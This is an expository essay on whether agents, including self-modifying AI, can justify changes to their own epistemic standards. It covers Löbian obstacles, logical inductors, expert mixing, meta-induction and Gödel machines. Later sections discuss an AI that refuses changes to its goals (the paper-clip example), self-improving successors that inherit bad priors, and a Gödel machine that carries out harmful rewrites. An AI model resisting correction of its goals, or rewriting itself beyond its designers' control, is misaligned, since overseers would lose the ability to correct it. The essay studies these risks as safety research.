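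Demski and colleagues regard faith in the maximum as a weak point. It requires the agent to know how good its next move will be before it knows what the move is, like a chess player who can value a position exactly but hasn't found the winning line. That comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The agent must also have expectations about its own expectations, and the 2013 framework that makes this safe cannot be run in practice. Demski and colleagues present their theorems as mathematical sketches.

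The result also has less to do with epistemic standards than its subject suggests, because the modifications it covers replace one action with another and leave the agent's original credences unchanged. An agent with terrible original credences would therefore be just as content with itself.

Even so, Demski prefers this approach and has lost interest in tiling based on Löb's theorem. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, with solutions that look much less suspicious than those for proof-based agents. He also thinks maximising expected value is a better picture of an agent than proving every action safe. He seems right about the suspicious solutions, given the countdown from an unspecified number. But the probabilistic theorem gets its strength from assuming how much the agent already trusts its own calculations, and that trust is much of what one hoped to derive.

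### Predicting oneself

An agent might also predict its own actions along with everything else, as in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). The agent's hypotheses there describe whole universes that include the agent and the way it learns, so each action it takes is evidence about what kind of agent it is. Its predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses.

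That condition is hard to meet. Solomonoff induction, the standard theoretical model of a universal predictor, weighs every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. But no computer can run it, so it isn't among its own hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. They prove that the predictors they call reflective universal inductors exist.

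*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains why the oracle must answer some questions at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer is wrong. If the oracle tosses a fair coin to choose its answer, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and neither answer is an error. The program refers to itself in the same way as the sentence G, but the oracle handles this by answering at random instead of having a blind spot.

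An agent with a reflective oracle can have correct beliefs about itself, but this doesn't solve the forecaster's problem. The oracle is something no program can compute, and with it the agent never has to guess the result of a calculation that it lacks the computing power to finish. Its later predictions are better because it has observed more, as the forecaster's are after checking the barometer.

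### New standards, or more time?

A logical inductor runs the same program on day 1 and day 1,000,000, so when it expects its later credences to be better, it is approving the same standards run for longer. This discussion began by defining epistemic standards as rules that go from evidence to belief, but it is more sensible to let the rules take computing time as well as evidence. The forecaster had the same evidence when her credence in "prime" was 0.27 as when it was 0.38. Read strictly, the original definition implies that every division gave her new standards, and that she could show in advance that they would be an improvement. That would refute the no-proof claim far too easily. If the rules also take computing time, she had one set of standards throughout.

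An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat, described by Demski and colleagues, supports this reading. Eisenstat modifies a logical inductor so that its credences tomorrow always equal its credences today conditional on a complete list of tomorrow's credences. A day of thinking then becomes an ordinary Bayesian update on the result of that thinking. The construction is still incomplete, because its conditions allow the inductor to assign probability 1 to its credences staying the same tomorrow. It would then have assigned probability zero to any change.

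Traders that predict well gain influence over the market's prices, and those that predict badly lose it, so after a million days the inductor may rely on patterns that had no influence at the start. But these traders are like the forecaster's statistical methods, since the inductor judges them all by what they earn, and that rule doesn't change.

Dai's requirement also covered building a more powerful version of oneself. The self-trust theorem supports this if the new version is the same program on a faster machine, because the new version would have tonight the credences the old one would have reached next year. The theorem doesn't cover a successor with a different program. It also doesn't help an inductor decide whether to judge traders by something other than their earnings, which is the kind of change Beckstead had in mind.

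## Can an agent prove that combining its standards with others will cost it little?

An agent can run its own program alongside a rival it can't vouch for, average their forecasts and shift weight towards whichever does better, much as a logical inductor's prices shift towards the traders that profit. It can also prove in advance how much accuracy it could lose by doing this, compared with using its own program alone. The proof assumes nothing about how the world will turn out, so it doesn't depend on the agent's credences.

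Suppose the forecaster has her pressure charts and an almanac, and gives each a weight of ½. With N methods, she would give each a weight of 1/N. Every day she does the following:

1. She collects a forecast from each method.
2. She announces the weighted average of the forecasts.
3. She sees whether it rains and records each method's loss, such as its squared error.
4. She multiplies each method's weight by e^(−η × loss), then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

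The learning rate η (eta) controls how fast the weights change. If the charts give 0.8 and the almanac gives 0.3, she announces 0.55. If it then rains, the charts' loss is 0.04 and the almanac's is 0.49. With η at 0.0235, the charts' weight rises only from 0.5 to 0.503. After 100 days like this one it is 0.74, and after 1,000 it is above 0.999.

The guarantee requires every loss to lie between 0 and 1 and the loss to be convex in the forecast. Convexity means that an average of several forecasts never has a greater loss than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex. In the example, her forecast of 0.55 had a loss of 0.20, while the two methods' losses averaged 0.265.

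If she knows the number of rounds T in advance and sets η to √(8 ln N / T), her total loss will exceed that of the best method by at most

√((T/2) ln N).

This is a theorem from Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's 2006 textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, restated in *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025). For two methods and 10,000 days, the limit is √(5,000 × 0.693), or about 59, which is 0.006 a day. With 1,000 methods, it is only 186. If she doesn't know how long she will be forecasting, she can lower η gradually. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) gives the limit in that case as √(T ln N), or about 83 for two methods and 10,000 days.

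The proof tracks W, the sum of the weights without rescaling. Each weight starts at 1, so W starts at N. Let A be the forecaster's total loss and B the best method's.

1. The best method's weight ends at e^(−ηB), so W ends at no less than that.
2. If the weighted average of the methods' losses on some day is a, then W shrinks that day to at most e^(−ηa + η²/8) times its previous size. This follows from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, and it needs losses between 0 and 1.
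3. By convexity, her own loss that day is at most a. So after T days, W is at most N × e^(−ηA + Tη²/8).
4. Comparing the two limits on W gives A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8. The chosen η makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

The guarantee would hold even if an opponent chose each day's weather after hearing her forecast. Copying whichever method is currently ahead has no such guarantee. Suppose one method always forecasts 1 and another always forecasts 0. An opponent could make the leading method wrong every day. Over 10,000 days, someone who copied the leader would have a total loss of 10,000, while the better method would have a loss of at most 5,000.

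For squared error, she can guarantee a limit much lower than 59. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives a limit of (ln N)/η for N methods, under a class of losses that includes squared error when η is ½. With two methods, the limit is 2 ln 2, or about 1.4 in total, however many days she forecasts.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't depend on the forecaster knowing how a method works, so it is useful where proofs of soundness are unavailable. An agent that can't prove a stronger theory consistent can still add forecasts from a program that uses that theory to the mixture, and prove that the extra loss will be small.

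To do this, the agent needs to find out how every method would have scored on every round. That is easy with weather forecasts, because seeing the day's weather is enough to score them all. It is harder with actions. A doctor who gives a patient one drug, for example, doesn't see how that patient would have done on another. Some versions of the combining procedure handle such cases, but the agent must sometimes try options that look worse, and the limits on its losses are somewhat weaker.

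The guarantee also compares losses only on the outcomes that actually occurred. If a diver's confidence affects her dives, a method that always announced certainty might have led to a different series of dives, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Finally, the limit grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If one bad round can cost a trillion dollars, the limit for two methods and 10,000 rounds is 59 trillion dollars. If an agent could press a button that destroys the Earth, it can't learn from experience which of its methods to trust when deciding whether to press it.

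### Judging methods by their record

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used these theorems to answer David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that we can't justify expecting the future to resemble the past by pointing out that this expectation has been right so far, because that argument is itself an induction. Someone who always expects the opposite of what has happened before could argue just as well that her method has always failed and will therefore succeed next time.

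In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach tried to show that induction will succeed if any method does. If events have stable long-run frequencies, induction will find them, and if they don't, he thought, nothing will work. But a clairvoyant might predict events that have no stable frequencies. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) avoids this objection by applying induction to methods instead of events. If the clairvoyant had the best record, Schurz's mixture of methods would soon follow her predictions.

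Schurz's argument has two steps. The theorem shows, without induction, that weighting methods by their record will do nearly as well as the best of them. Experience then shows that scientific methods have a better record than astrology or prophecy, so the mixture gives scientific methods most of the weight. Schurz doesn't claim that induction is reliable. The mixture is at most "the best of a bad lot" if every method fails, because then it fails too.

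The argument covers only methods that are accessible to the agent. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi) explains that a method is accessible in Schurz's sense if the agent knows its predictions and keeps a record of its success. Schurz thinks it is fair to ignore all other methods, since nobody can use them. But people keep inventing methods, and *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (Sterkenburg, 2019) argued that the justification must still hold when new ones are added. Schurz has a theorem that covers growing collections, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially.

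An earlier paper, Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, points out that a method can have the most weight without having much influence. If the charts have a weight of 0.1 and a hundred almanacs have 0.009 each, the charts outweigh each almanac, but if the charts give 0.8 and the almanacs all give 0.2, the mixture gives 0.26. Following science is justified only if its record is so much better than its rivals' that the mixture nearly matches it. Even then, Sterkenburg argues, the justification holds only for now, because a rival may do better later. Schurz (2024) responds to this charge in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*.

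Bakshi raises the further problem of a twin method, which has agreed with the charts every day so far but will give the opposite forecast tomorrow. It has the same record and therefore the same weight, so if the charts give 0.8 and the twin gives 0.2, the average is 0.5. Tomoji Shogenji suggested including twins that switch on any later day, most of which would still agree with the charts tomorrow. Schurz replies that a twin may switch many times, and that half of all such twins will disagree with the charts tomorrow. He prefers to keep records only for the ordinary methods. A variant of the mixture then does nearly as well in the long run as any twin that switches among the ordinary methods, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of days. This answers the problem well as far as losses are concerned, but someone still has to decide which methods are ordinary,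 and can't do so from their records.

In *Tracking Track Records* (2000), the philosopher Peter Lipton defends the more familiar practice of trusting a good record. A meteorologist once told him that "persistence forecasting", which means predicting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's, still compared well with more sophisticated techniques. Lipton saw nothing wrong with judging the method's prospects by its past success, even though that judgment, like the method itself, assumes that the future will resemble the past.

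Lipton thinks self-certification makes such an argument worthless. If you think an instrument has been accurate only because you believed its readings, its record is no evidence of its accuracy. The record helps if you checked it independently and would have noticed if the instrument had been unreliable. Lipton accepts that this won't persuade a sceptic who rejects all induction, but he thinks it gives everyone else a real reason.

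His distinction matters for the mixture too. If the forecaster never looked outside and used the charts to determine afterwards whether it had rained, the charts could have a perfect record whatever the weather. The theorem would still hold for the losses she recorded, but those losses would no longer measure accuracy.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results that seem to rule out any such justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether her oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each morning from the earlier ones. Every rule makes three correct predictions in one history, two in three histories, one in three histories and none in the remaining history. If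 all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is therefore wrong half the time on average. Wolpert concluded that choosing the method that does best on test data is no better justified than choosing the one that does worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that treating all histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that nobody can learn, since after any number of tasty breakfasts the chance of another would still be one half. Wolpert thought that anyone who rejects this assumption must justify a different one, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he first has to justify his own. Without that assumption, only a weaker result remains, which is that for every rule that goes from data to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well.

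The mixing theorem is compatible with both results because it compares the mixture only with the methods in it. Wolpert's random world shows why the theorem's limit can't be much lower. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather for 10,000 days, and each day's penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Any forecast has an expected penalty of ½, so every forecaster has an expected total of 5,000. But either "always rain" or "always dry" will be lucky, and the better of the two will have a total of only about 4,960 on average. So no way of combining them can guarantee a total less than about 40 above the better one's, compared with the theorem's limit of 59.

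Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that many learning algorithms can be justified only relative to a model that the user supplies. Similarly, the forecaster's guarantee holds only relative to her list of methods. Once she fixes the list, her mixture is itself a rule for turning data into forecasts, so in some situations it will do badly while a method that isn't on the list does well.

### A Bayesian with two methods

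Some agents already mix methods without deciding to. Suppose a Bayesian gives each of two methods for predicting the weather a prior probability of ½ of being right, and scores her forecasts of rain by logarithmic loss. Her total loss over many days is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the whole record of rainy and dry days.

Her probability for any record is the average of the two methods' probabilities for it, so it is at least half the better method's probability. Halving a probability adds ln 2 to the loss, so her total loss exceeds the better method's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however long she forecasts. As Sterkenburg notes, conditionalizing gives her exactly the weights of step 4 with η equal to 1.

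If a method starts with a prior of w instead of ½, the combination can score worse than that method by at most −ln w. The forecaster who gave 0.2 to the hypothesis that her 0.9 should be 0.7 could score worse than that hypothesis by at most ln 5, or about 1.6. If a hypothesis has a prior of 0, there is no limit on how much worse than it the combination can score.

This Bayesian applies her existing standards when she mixes, because mixing follows from her credences and her rule for learning. She would have to change those standards to stop mixing.

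### Insurance for the certain

The stubborn forecaster, who was certain of her 0.9, is in a different position. Suppose she considers mixing her forecast with a rival's constant forecast of 0.7, using squared error and η = ½. The table gives the total penalties over 10,000 days.

| Wet days | Always 0.9 | Always 0.7 | The mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 900 | 1,300 | at most 901.4 |
| 7,000 | 2,500 | 2,100 | at most 2,101.4 |

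She is practically certain that the result will be close to the first row, so she expects mixing to increase her penalty. On the first day she would announce 0.8, which by her own credences adds 0.01 to her expected penalty. Like any coherent agent with a strictly proper measure, she expects her own forecast to do better than the average. But she can also prove that mixing will never add more than 1.4 to her total penalty, and the proof would hold even if her credences were badly wrong.

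By mixing, she therefore gives up little to protect herself against something she is sure won't happen. Schurz argues that even a forecaster with good reason to trust one method should mix it with the others and follow the mixture. If the only possibilities were the two rows of the table, mixing would be worthwhile for anyone who gave the second row a probability above about 0.35 per cent. But a coherent forecaster with that much doubt would already be mixing by Bayes' rule. Schurz's advice is most useful to people whose credences leave out doubts they really have, perhaps because they adopted a simple model for convenience.

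Mixing reduces the most that the forecaster could lose by not having used the rival's method. If she always announces 0.9 and every day is dry, she loses 3,200 more than the rival, whereas the mixture can never lose over 1.4 more than the rival. If "improvement" means a smaller worst-case shortfall, a consistent agent can prove that mixing is an improvement. It isn't one in either of the senses distinguished at the start, because it isn't better on average by the forecaster's own credences, and it does slightly worse than her original method if she was right all along.

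The no-proof claim still holds here. If the forecaster ultimately judges methods by their worst shortfall, then always announcing 0.9 was only a tool, and mixing was already better by her fundamental standards. If she ultimately judges them by expected penalty, she has proved only that the mixture can't be much worse, since a smaller worst shortfall doesn't make it better by her standards.

That is useful because people who disagree can accept the same proof. If the forecaster who gives rain 0.7 and her colleague who gives it 0.6 have to issue joint forecasts, both can prove that using the mixture will increase their loss by at most 1.4 compared with forecasting alone, and neither has to change their mind about the weather.

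However, they must agree on how to score a forecast, because the theorem is about total losses under a single measure. It can't combine judging methods by their average squared error with judging them by their worst single miss, so it doesn't help the forecaster whose colleague wants her to replace one rule with the other.

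## Can an agent be left to correct bad standards after it is built?

The forecaster and her colleague disagreed about how to score forecasts, but each rule might suit some purpose. Designers could also build an agent whose fundamental standards are bad. They couldn't count on the agent to object, because an agent that judges its bad standards by those same standards can still approve of them, as with Carnap's λ = 0.

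### Learning backwards

Laplace's rule of succession, which is Carnap's method with λ = 2, gives rain a credence of (R + 1) / (R + D + 2) after R wet days and D dry ones. Suppose an agent swaps the counts and uses (D + 1) / (R + D + 2) instead. The more often something has happened, the less this agent expects it to happen again. Its credences are coherent, because any rule that gives a probability for the next day after every possible record also fixes a probability for every sequence of days.

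The table shows how this agent does in a desert where it never rains.

| Dry days so far | Credence in rain tomorrow | Penalty the agent expects | Penalty if tomorrow is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The agent grows more confident in its forecasts as they get worse. Its forecast for tomorrow will beat Laplace's if and only if it rains. After 100 dry days it is 99 per cent sure of rain, so it is equally sure that its forecast will beat Laplace's. By its own credences, switching to Laplace's forecast would raise its expected penalty from 0.01 to 0.97.

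The remedies that helped other agents don't help this one. It could compare its model with the record, as the stubborn forecaster did, and the model would fit badly, since it gave 100 dry days in a row a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. But a bad fit is a reason to drop a model only if the agent expects the bad fit to continue, and this agent doesn't. Mixing its forecasts with Laplace's would limit its losses, but it expects mixing to make its forecasts less accurate.

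Expecting a reversal is sometimes reasonable. If seven of the first ten cards from a shuffled pack are red, 19 red and 23 black cards remain, so the next card is more likely to be black. The backward agent is wrong about what kind of world it lives in, but its reasoning contains no contradiction for it to find. Beckstead's no-proof claim, read as a claim about expected accuracy, is true of this agent, even though nobody would call its standards minimally decent.

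### Faults that don't look like faults

In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) used the title phrase for features that can differ between self-modifying AIs even though each prefers to keep its own version. His main example is goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill people and he objects to that now. An AI that wants only to make paper clips would likewise refuse a change that made it stop wanting to make them.

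Yudkowsky thinks an AI that is getting better at understanding the world will probably correct faults such as losing at poker or failing to understand general relativity without special help, because they are faults by its own standards. It has no similar reason to correct its goals, its decision theory or its prior, meaning the credences it had before any evidence. One of his examples of a bad prior leaves an AI open to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets the AI's money by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for.

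Evidence can still overturn what such an agent believes. Suppose the backward agent had started with a credence of one in a million that Laplace's rule was the right one. A record of n dry days is n! times as likely under Laplace's rule as under the backward one, and 10! is about 3.6 million, so ten dry days would lead the agent to favour Laplace's rule. The only reason the backward agent cannot correct itself is that it gave no credence at all to Laplace's rule or anything like it.

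"Minimally decent" must therefore mean more than consistent, coherent and self-approving, since the backward agent is all three. At the least, an agent with decent standards has to give some credence to the regularities that hold in its world. Whether its standards meet this condition depends on the world, so the agent can't find out by examining its standards alone.

This condition is hard to make precise. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the idea that rational priors favour what is true in our world and in all nearby possible worlds. That would explain why nobody should have been confident, before seeing any evidence, that Obama would win the 2008 election, since he might have lost. But it is also irrational to believe without evidence that space-time is non-Euclidean, even though it is. The idea can explain this only if worlds with Euclidean space-time count as nearby while worlds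 where we are brains in vats count as distant, even though the laws of nature permit brains in vats and rule out Euclidean space-time.

### Hypotheses with no credence

Even careful designers might give an agent a prior that excludes the truth. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens who sell black boxes that solve the halting problem. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of, and it never makes a mistake. But the AI that protects Earth from fraud uses the prior of Solomonoff induction, which gives credence only to computable worlds. No computable world contains such a box, so the AI gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, attributes the sample's record to chance and forbids the sale.

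A richer prior has the same problem with a more powerful box. If the AI's prior covered every world that a computer with a halting oracle could compute, it would allow for the original box but give zero credence to one that solved the halting problem for those computers. Dai had hoped to avoid the problem at every level by measuring a world's complexity by the length of its shortest description in the language of set theory. But that prior gives zero credence to a device that can tell whether any given statement of set theory is true, because the language of set theory can't describe such a device. Dai wasn't sure whether induction is impossible to formalise, whether nobody has found the right formalism yet, or whether our intuitions about these devices are mistaken.

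When Dai returned to the problem in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), Yudkowsky answered that Solomonoff's prior is meant to predict the universe as well as any computable method could, not to assume that the universe is computable. Those methods include the reasoning of a scientist who believes in the box. This makes Dai's story less alarming. Any finite list of answers is computable, so the AI needn't attribute the record to chance. It can suppose that the box runs each program for an enormous but finite number of steps, and then trust the box on every question that anyone could check. It would predict as well as the scientists but could never agree with them about what the box is.

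Humans seem able to revise their epistemic standards. Dai (2010), in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, pointed out that people once had no concept of probability, later developed the universal prior, and then began to doubt it. An agent that maximises expected utility using that prior couldn't discover that the prior is wrong. Dai suggested three possible explanations for the difference. Perhaps nearly all minds can do philosophy and such maximisers are rare exceptions, perhaps evolution gave us the ability as a side effect of something else, or perhaps we were just lucky. Only the first would give reason to hope that an arbitrary AI would correct its own standards.

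Philosophers of science face a milder version of this difficulty, the problem of new theories. In 1900 nobody had thought of general relativity, so conditionalizing on observations of Mercury's orbit couldn't have led anyone to it. In 1970 Abner Shimony proposed reserving some credence for a "catch-all", the hypothesis that the true theory is one nobody has suggested yet.

The stubborn forecaster could have reserved 0.05 in this way. But a catch-all makes no definite forecasts, so she couldn't have calculated how well a run of dry days fitted it. When she thought of a new model, her rule for learning wouldn't have determined how much of the 0.05 to give it. She would also have needed to judge which new ideas deserve to be taken seriously, and designers who want an agent to invent theories have to provide for that judgment.

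### Agreeing with a rule and using it

An agent may also accept the right rule and still be unable to follow it. Saul Kripke raised this problem in 1974 against W. V. Quine's view that experience could lead us to revise any belief, including the laws of logic. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Birman, named it the adoption problem in 2015.

*How to adopt a logic*, by Cohnitz and Nicolai, quotes an example of Kripke's from Padró. A man can't see that a universal statement implies each of its instances. He believes that all ravens are black, but he doesn't conclude that a particular raven in a dark room is black. His teacher tells him that every universal statement implies its instances, and he believes her. But this is itself a universal statement, so to apply it to the one about ravens, he would have to infer an instance from it, which he can't do. Lewis Carroll described a similar difficulty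 in 1895 with modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A then B".

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, trace the difficulty to the assumption that following any rule requires an inference, as when a chess player who wants to castle checks that she meets the conditions and infers that she is allowed to. If that is right, nobody can learn to infer by first accepting a rule for inferring. They think one can resist the assumption, and they see no difficulty in a community slipping into a new habit of inference without considering any rule. But they argue that a related problem remains for many basic principles, and that purely empirical findings couldn't overturn all of logic.

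Cohnitz and Nicolai think the problem affects very few rules. Suppose someone doesn't infer "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". If her teacher states the general rule, she can use it straight away, as long as she can already use modus ponens and has a limited ability to apply patterns to cases. They conclude that people with basic reasoning skills can adopt the rules that matter in real disputes about logic. They also report a suggestion by Michael Devitt and Jillian Rose Roberts that training can teach someone to reason in a new way even where accepting a principle can't.

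Other critics deny that the problem has the consequences Kripke drew from it. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, disputes the inference that logic cannot be revised because some of its principles cannot be adopted. Boyd (2022), in *The Adoption Problem and Relativism About Logic*, argues that experience could still confirm logical laws. Birman (2023), in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, thinks the problem raises the wider question of whether logical principles play any fundamental part in how people infer.

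The critics' point about training is important for machines because a program that lacked universal instantiation couldn't acquire it by reading a textbook or following a general instruction for installing it. A programmer could add it, or trial and error could produce it. The backward agent, by contrast, can state Laplace's rule and calculate with it, but its standards give it no reason to adopt the rule.

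### What Christiano would leave to the machines

Christiano thought designers could leave most of this work until later. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an Arbital essay, he starts with an agent that shares its designers' values and estimates things as well as they do. If this agent considers building a successor, it will estimate the value of the successor's existence as it would any other quantity. Its estimate won't err in a predictable direction, so the agent will weigh the risks as sensibly as its designers would.

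He also rejected the idea that a system would rewrite itself a billion times, which had made Yudkowsky want proofs. Ten improvements of 30 per cent make a system over 13 times as efficient, and by then it has made its original designers' work obsolete. If each of the ten carried a risk of one in a thousand, the total risk would be about 1 per cent. One commenter objected that 30 per cent is a lot for a single change in machine learning, but with steps of 3 per cent, the same gain still takes only about 89 rewrites. Earlier versions could also monitor later ones and check that each change did what they intended.

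Christiano would therefore leave it to the first agent to work out how to make its successors reliable, and would leave standards of reasoning to it as well. In a section called "Standards of reasoning can't be outsourced", he answers the objection stated in the title, which is that if designers leave out some pattern of reasoning that humans accept, the agent will regard the pattern as an error and build successors that do the same. He replies that an agent that wants to predict well will provisionally accept whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. He thinks people similarly trust themselves because they have seen how reliable they are. He admits that it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, but suspects that researchers will have to solve this to build a human-level reasoner.

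Christiano's reply works for agents that treat a pattern's past success as a reason to rely on it. He excludes the backward agent, which treats past success as a reason for distrust, by assuming that the first agent estimates things as well as we do. In effect, he leaves the agent to correct every standard except the one by which it learns from its record.

Commenters questioned whether designers could count on such a starting point. A machine might take over most AI design while it is good only at mathematics and programming, and then improve itself without handling the risks as its designers would have wanted. One commenter said Nick Bostrom had named this the "competence gap". Christiano accepted that abilities might develop unevenly, but he thought it would be surprising if a machine could tell which other AIs would be effective without understanding why it was effective itself.

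The commenter also couldn't see how an AI that reasoned only about axioms would arrive at the ordinary natural numbers. Any list of axioms for them in standard logic that a computer could produce also fits structures with extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. On reflection, the commenter thought the AI might accept set theory because it is useful and then use it to single out the ordinary numbers. But if humans have some better reason for believing in them, the AI might dismiss that reason as human irrationality.

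Fallenstein's reply, *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, accepts much of Christiano's argument. Fallenstein thinks ten or twenty supervised improvements have a good chance of producing an agent that can work out how to improve itself safely from then on, if the first agent shares its designers' values, reasons as well as they do and has a design they understand. But Fallenstein questions whether anyone can be confident that the first agent meets those conditions.

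Fallenstein reports that Yudkowsky worried mainly about whether the agent would really pursue the goals its designers gave it. Christiano agreed that this was the main difficulty. Fallenstein worried more about whether the agent would reason well about problems unlike any in its tests. Yudkowsky at first thought it would be a sufficient test of the agent's reasoning if it proved fifty interesting theorems that top mathematicians judged correct and insightful. Fallenstein pointed out that this wouldn't show how the agent reacts when it discovers that it is wrong about what the world consists of. Designers also can't run a hundred intelligence explosions and count how many end well.

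### Did humanity need a proof?

Beckstead argued that AI developers might get past the Löbian obstacle in the same way humanity did. If we treat humanity as a single agent that modifies itself, genes and culture have changed how it thinks an enormous number of times, mostly by simple trial and error. Humans can now improve their own thinking, and nobody had to solve the Löbian obstacle first. Beckstead called this comparison one of "many weak arguments".

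One participant replied that many people of earlier ages would regard modern humans as monstrous and think the process had gone wrong, because it didn't preserve what they valued. This reply is more about values than epistemic standards, and an ancient astronomer would presumably have been delighted by modern eclipse predictions. But values and epistemic standards are hard to separate. Cardinal Bellarmine might have been appalled by how little weight most astronomers now give to Scripture, and he would have thought they had lost knowledge as well as piety.

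Yudkowsky replied that humans don't run into the Löbian obstacle because they don't know the exact conditions under which they will believe something, and wouldn't understand their own source code if they could read it. The obstacle appears in simple systems whose designers can say exactly what the system will believe. Human mathematicians can go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, but nobody knows how they do it or what would go wrong if someone started editing their neurons, so not knowing their own rules doesn't make such changes safe.

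The comparison also has a weakness that neither reply mentions. Human standards improved partly through natural selection, which doesn't require creatures to reflect on their standards. An animal that learned backwards would have avoided every place where it had found food, so it would have starved. This history suggests that developers should test many agents and discard the bad ones, but it gives no reason to expect a single bad agent to correct its own standards.

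### What has to be right at the start

Yudkowsky's argument implies that designers have to get the prior and the decision theory right themselves, since an AI would have no reason to correct either. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2016 page, Christiano agreed that mistakes in these won't fix themselves, but he preferred building an agent that defers to what humans would conclude on reflection about priors and decision theory as well as about values. He argued that designers need a way to make the agent defer about values anyway, and he wasn't convinced that an imperfect prior would cause a catastrophe in the meantime.

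Fallenstein also proposed that designers plant bad patterns of reasoning in the agent's memory to see whether it rejects them, and check whether it can add Con(PA) to Peano arithmetic. For an AI that only helps programmers with low-level tasks, Fallenstein thought a small protected layer that only humans can change would probably be enough. Beckstead's comparison suggests that developers may not need any special theory of self-trust, as long as they keep testing what they build.

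None of them suggests building an agent with arbitrary standards and waiting for it to improve. They disagree about how much designers have to settle first. Even Christiano's approach requires an agent that learns from experience roughly as we do. The backward agent couldn't defer to anyone, even if it wanted to, because it would expect "yes" to mean the opposite of what it had always meant before.

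## How do existing self-modifying systems decide that a change is an improvement?

Programs that rewrite parts of their own code now exist, and they find better versions by trial and error, as humanity did in Beckstead's comparison. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes an earlier design, in which a program can rewrite any of its own software as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Nobody has found a practical way to run such a program, but the design shows how much information a machine would need to change itself only on proof.

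### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. The first deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The second looks for useful rewrites by running many short programs that write proofs. It works in phases, each twice as long as the last, and gives shorter programs a larger share of the time. With ten possible instructions, a program of eight instructions gets about one hundred-millionth of the time. The search will eventually find any proof that this program would write, but it may take on the order of 100 million times as long as running the program alone.

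The machine has to prove that rewriting itself now would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and earns a point every ten steps, so it would earn 100 points if it never changed. A rewrite that takes 100 steps would let it earn a point every five steps, for a total of 180. But if 50 more steps of searching would turn up another rewrite that also takes 100 steps but lets it earn a point every four, waiting would bring over 210 points. In that case, a machine with true axioms couldn't prove that it should make the first rewrite.

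Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite the machine makes is better, by its utility function, than waiting for an alternative. He assumed that the axioms are consistent, but the argument needs them to be true, since a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. If the axioms are inconsistent, the machine is a working example of Beckstead's inconsistent agent. It can prove that any rewrite it considers is better than waiting, and it will carry out that rewrite however bad it is.

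Designers must supply axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs of events, the utility function and how the environment may respond, along with the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability. The machine can also treat anything it reads in its own memory, including its inputs, as a theorem, so it can learn from experience. But the axioms about the environment determine what it can conclude from those inputs. If they implied that rain becomes less likely each time it rains, the machine could prove that it should replace a forecaster that uses Laplace's rule with one that lowers its estimated chance of rain after each rainy day.

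The axioms are part of the software, so the machine may rewrite them too. The only parts it cannot change are those the hardware controls, such as the clock. To replace its axioms or its utility function, it must use the current ones to prove that it would gain from the change. An agent could prove this if, for example, someone offered it $10 to adopt an axiom about infinite sets.

Schmidhuber's own examples are more modest. In one, the machine could earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but it starts with a very general method that needs a long set-up phase. A short proof shows that it should skip the set-up and press the lever. In another, the machine doubles the speed of part of its proof search. Schmidhuber thinks this change may be easy to justify, but the proof may be harder than he suggests. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the Löbian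 obstacle prevents a consistent machine from proving that in general.

Schmidhuber accepted that his Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove is one. He thought this shouldn't worry anyone, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But humans can try a change without a proof and see whether it helps.

### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, in practice, nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests would seem to help a program that writes software, but it may confuse the program if the program was trained to use a different one. Their system therefore tests changes on coding problems.

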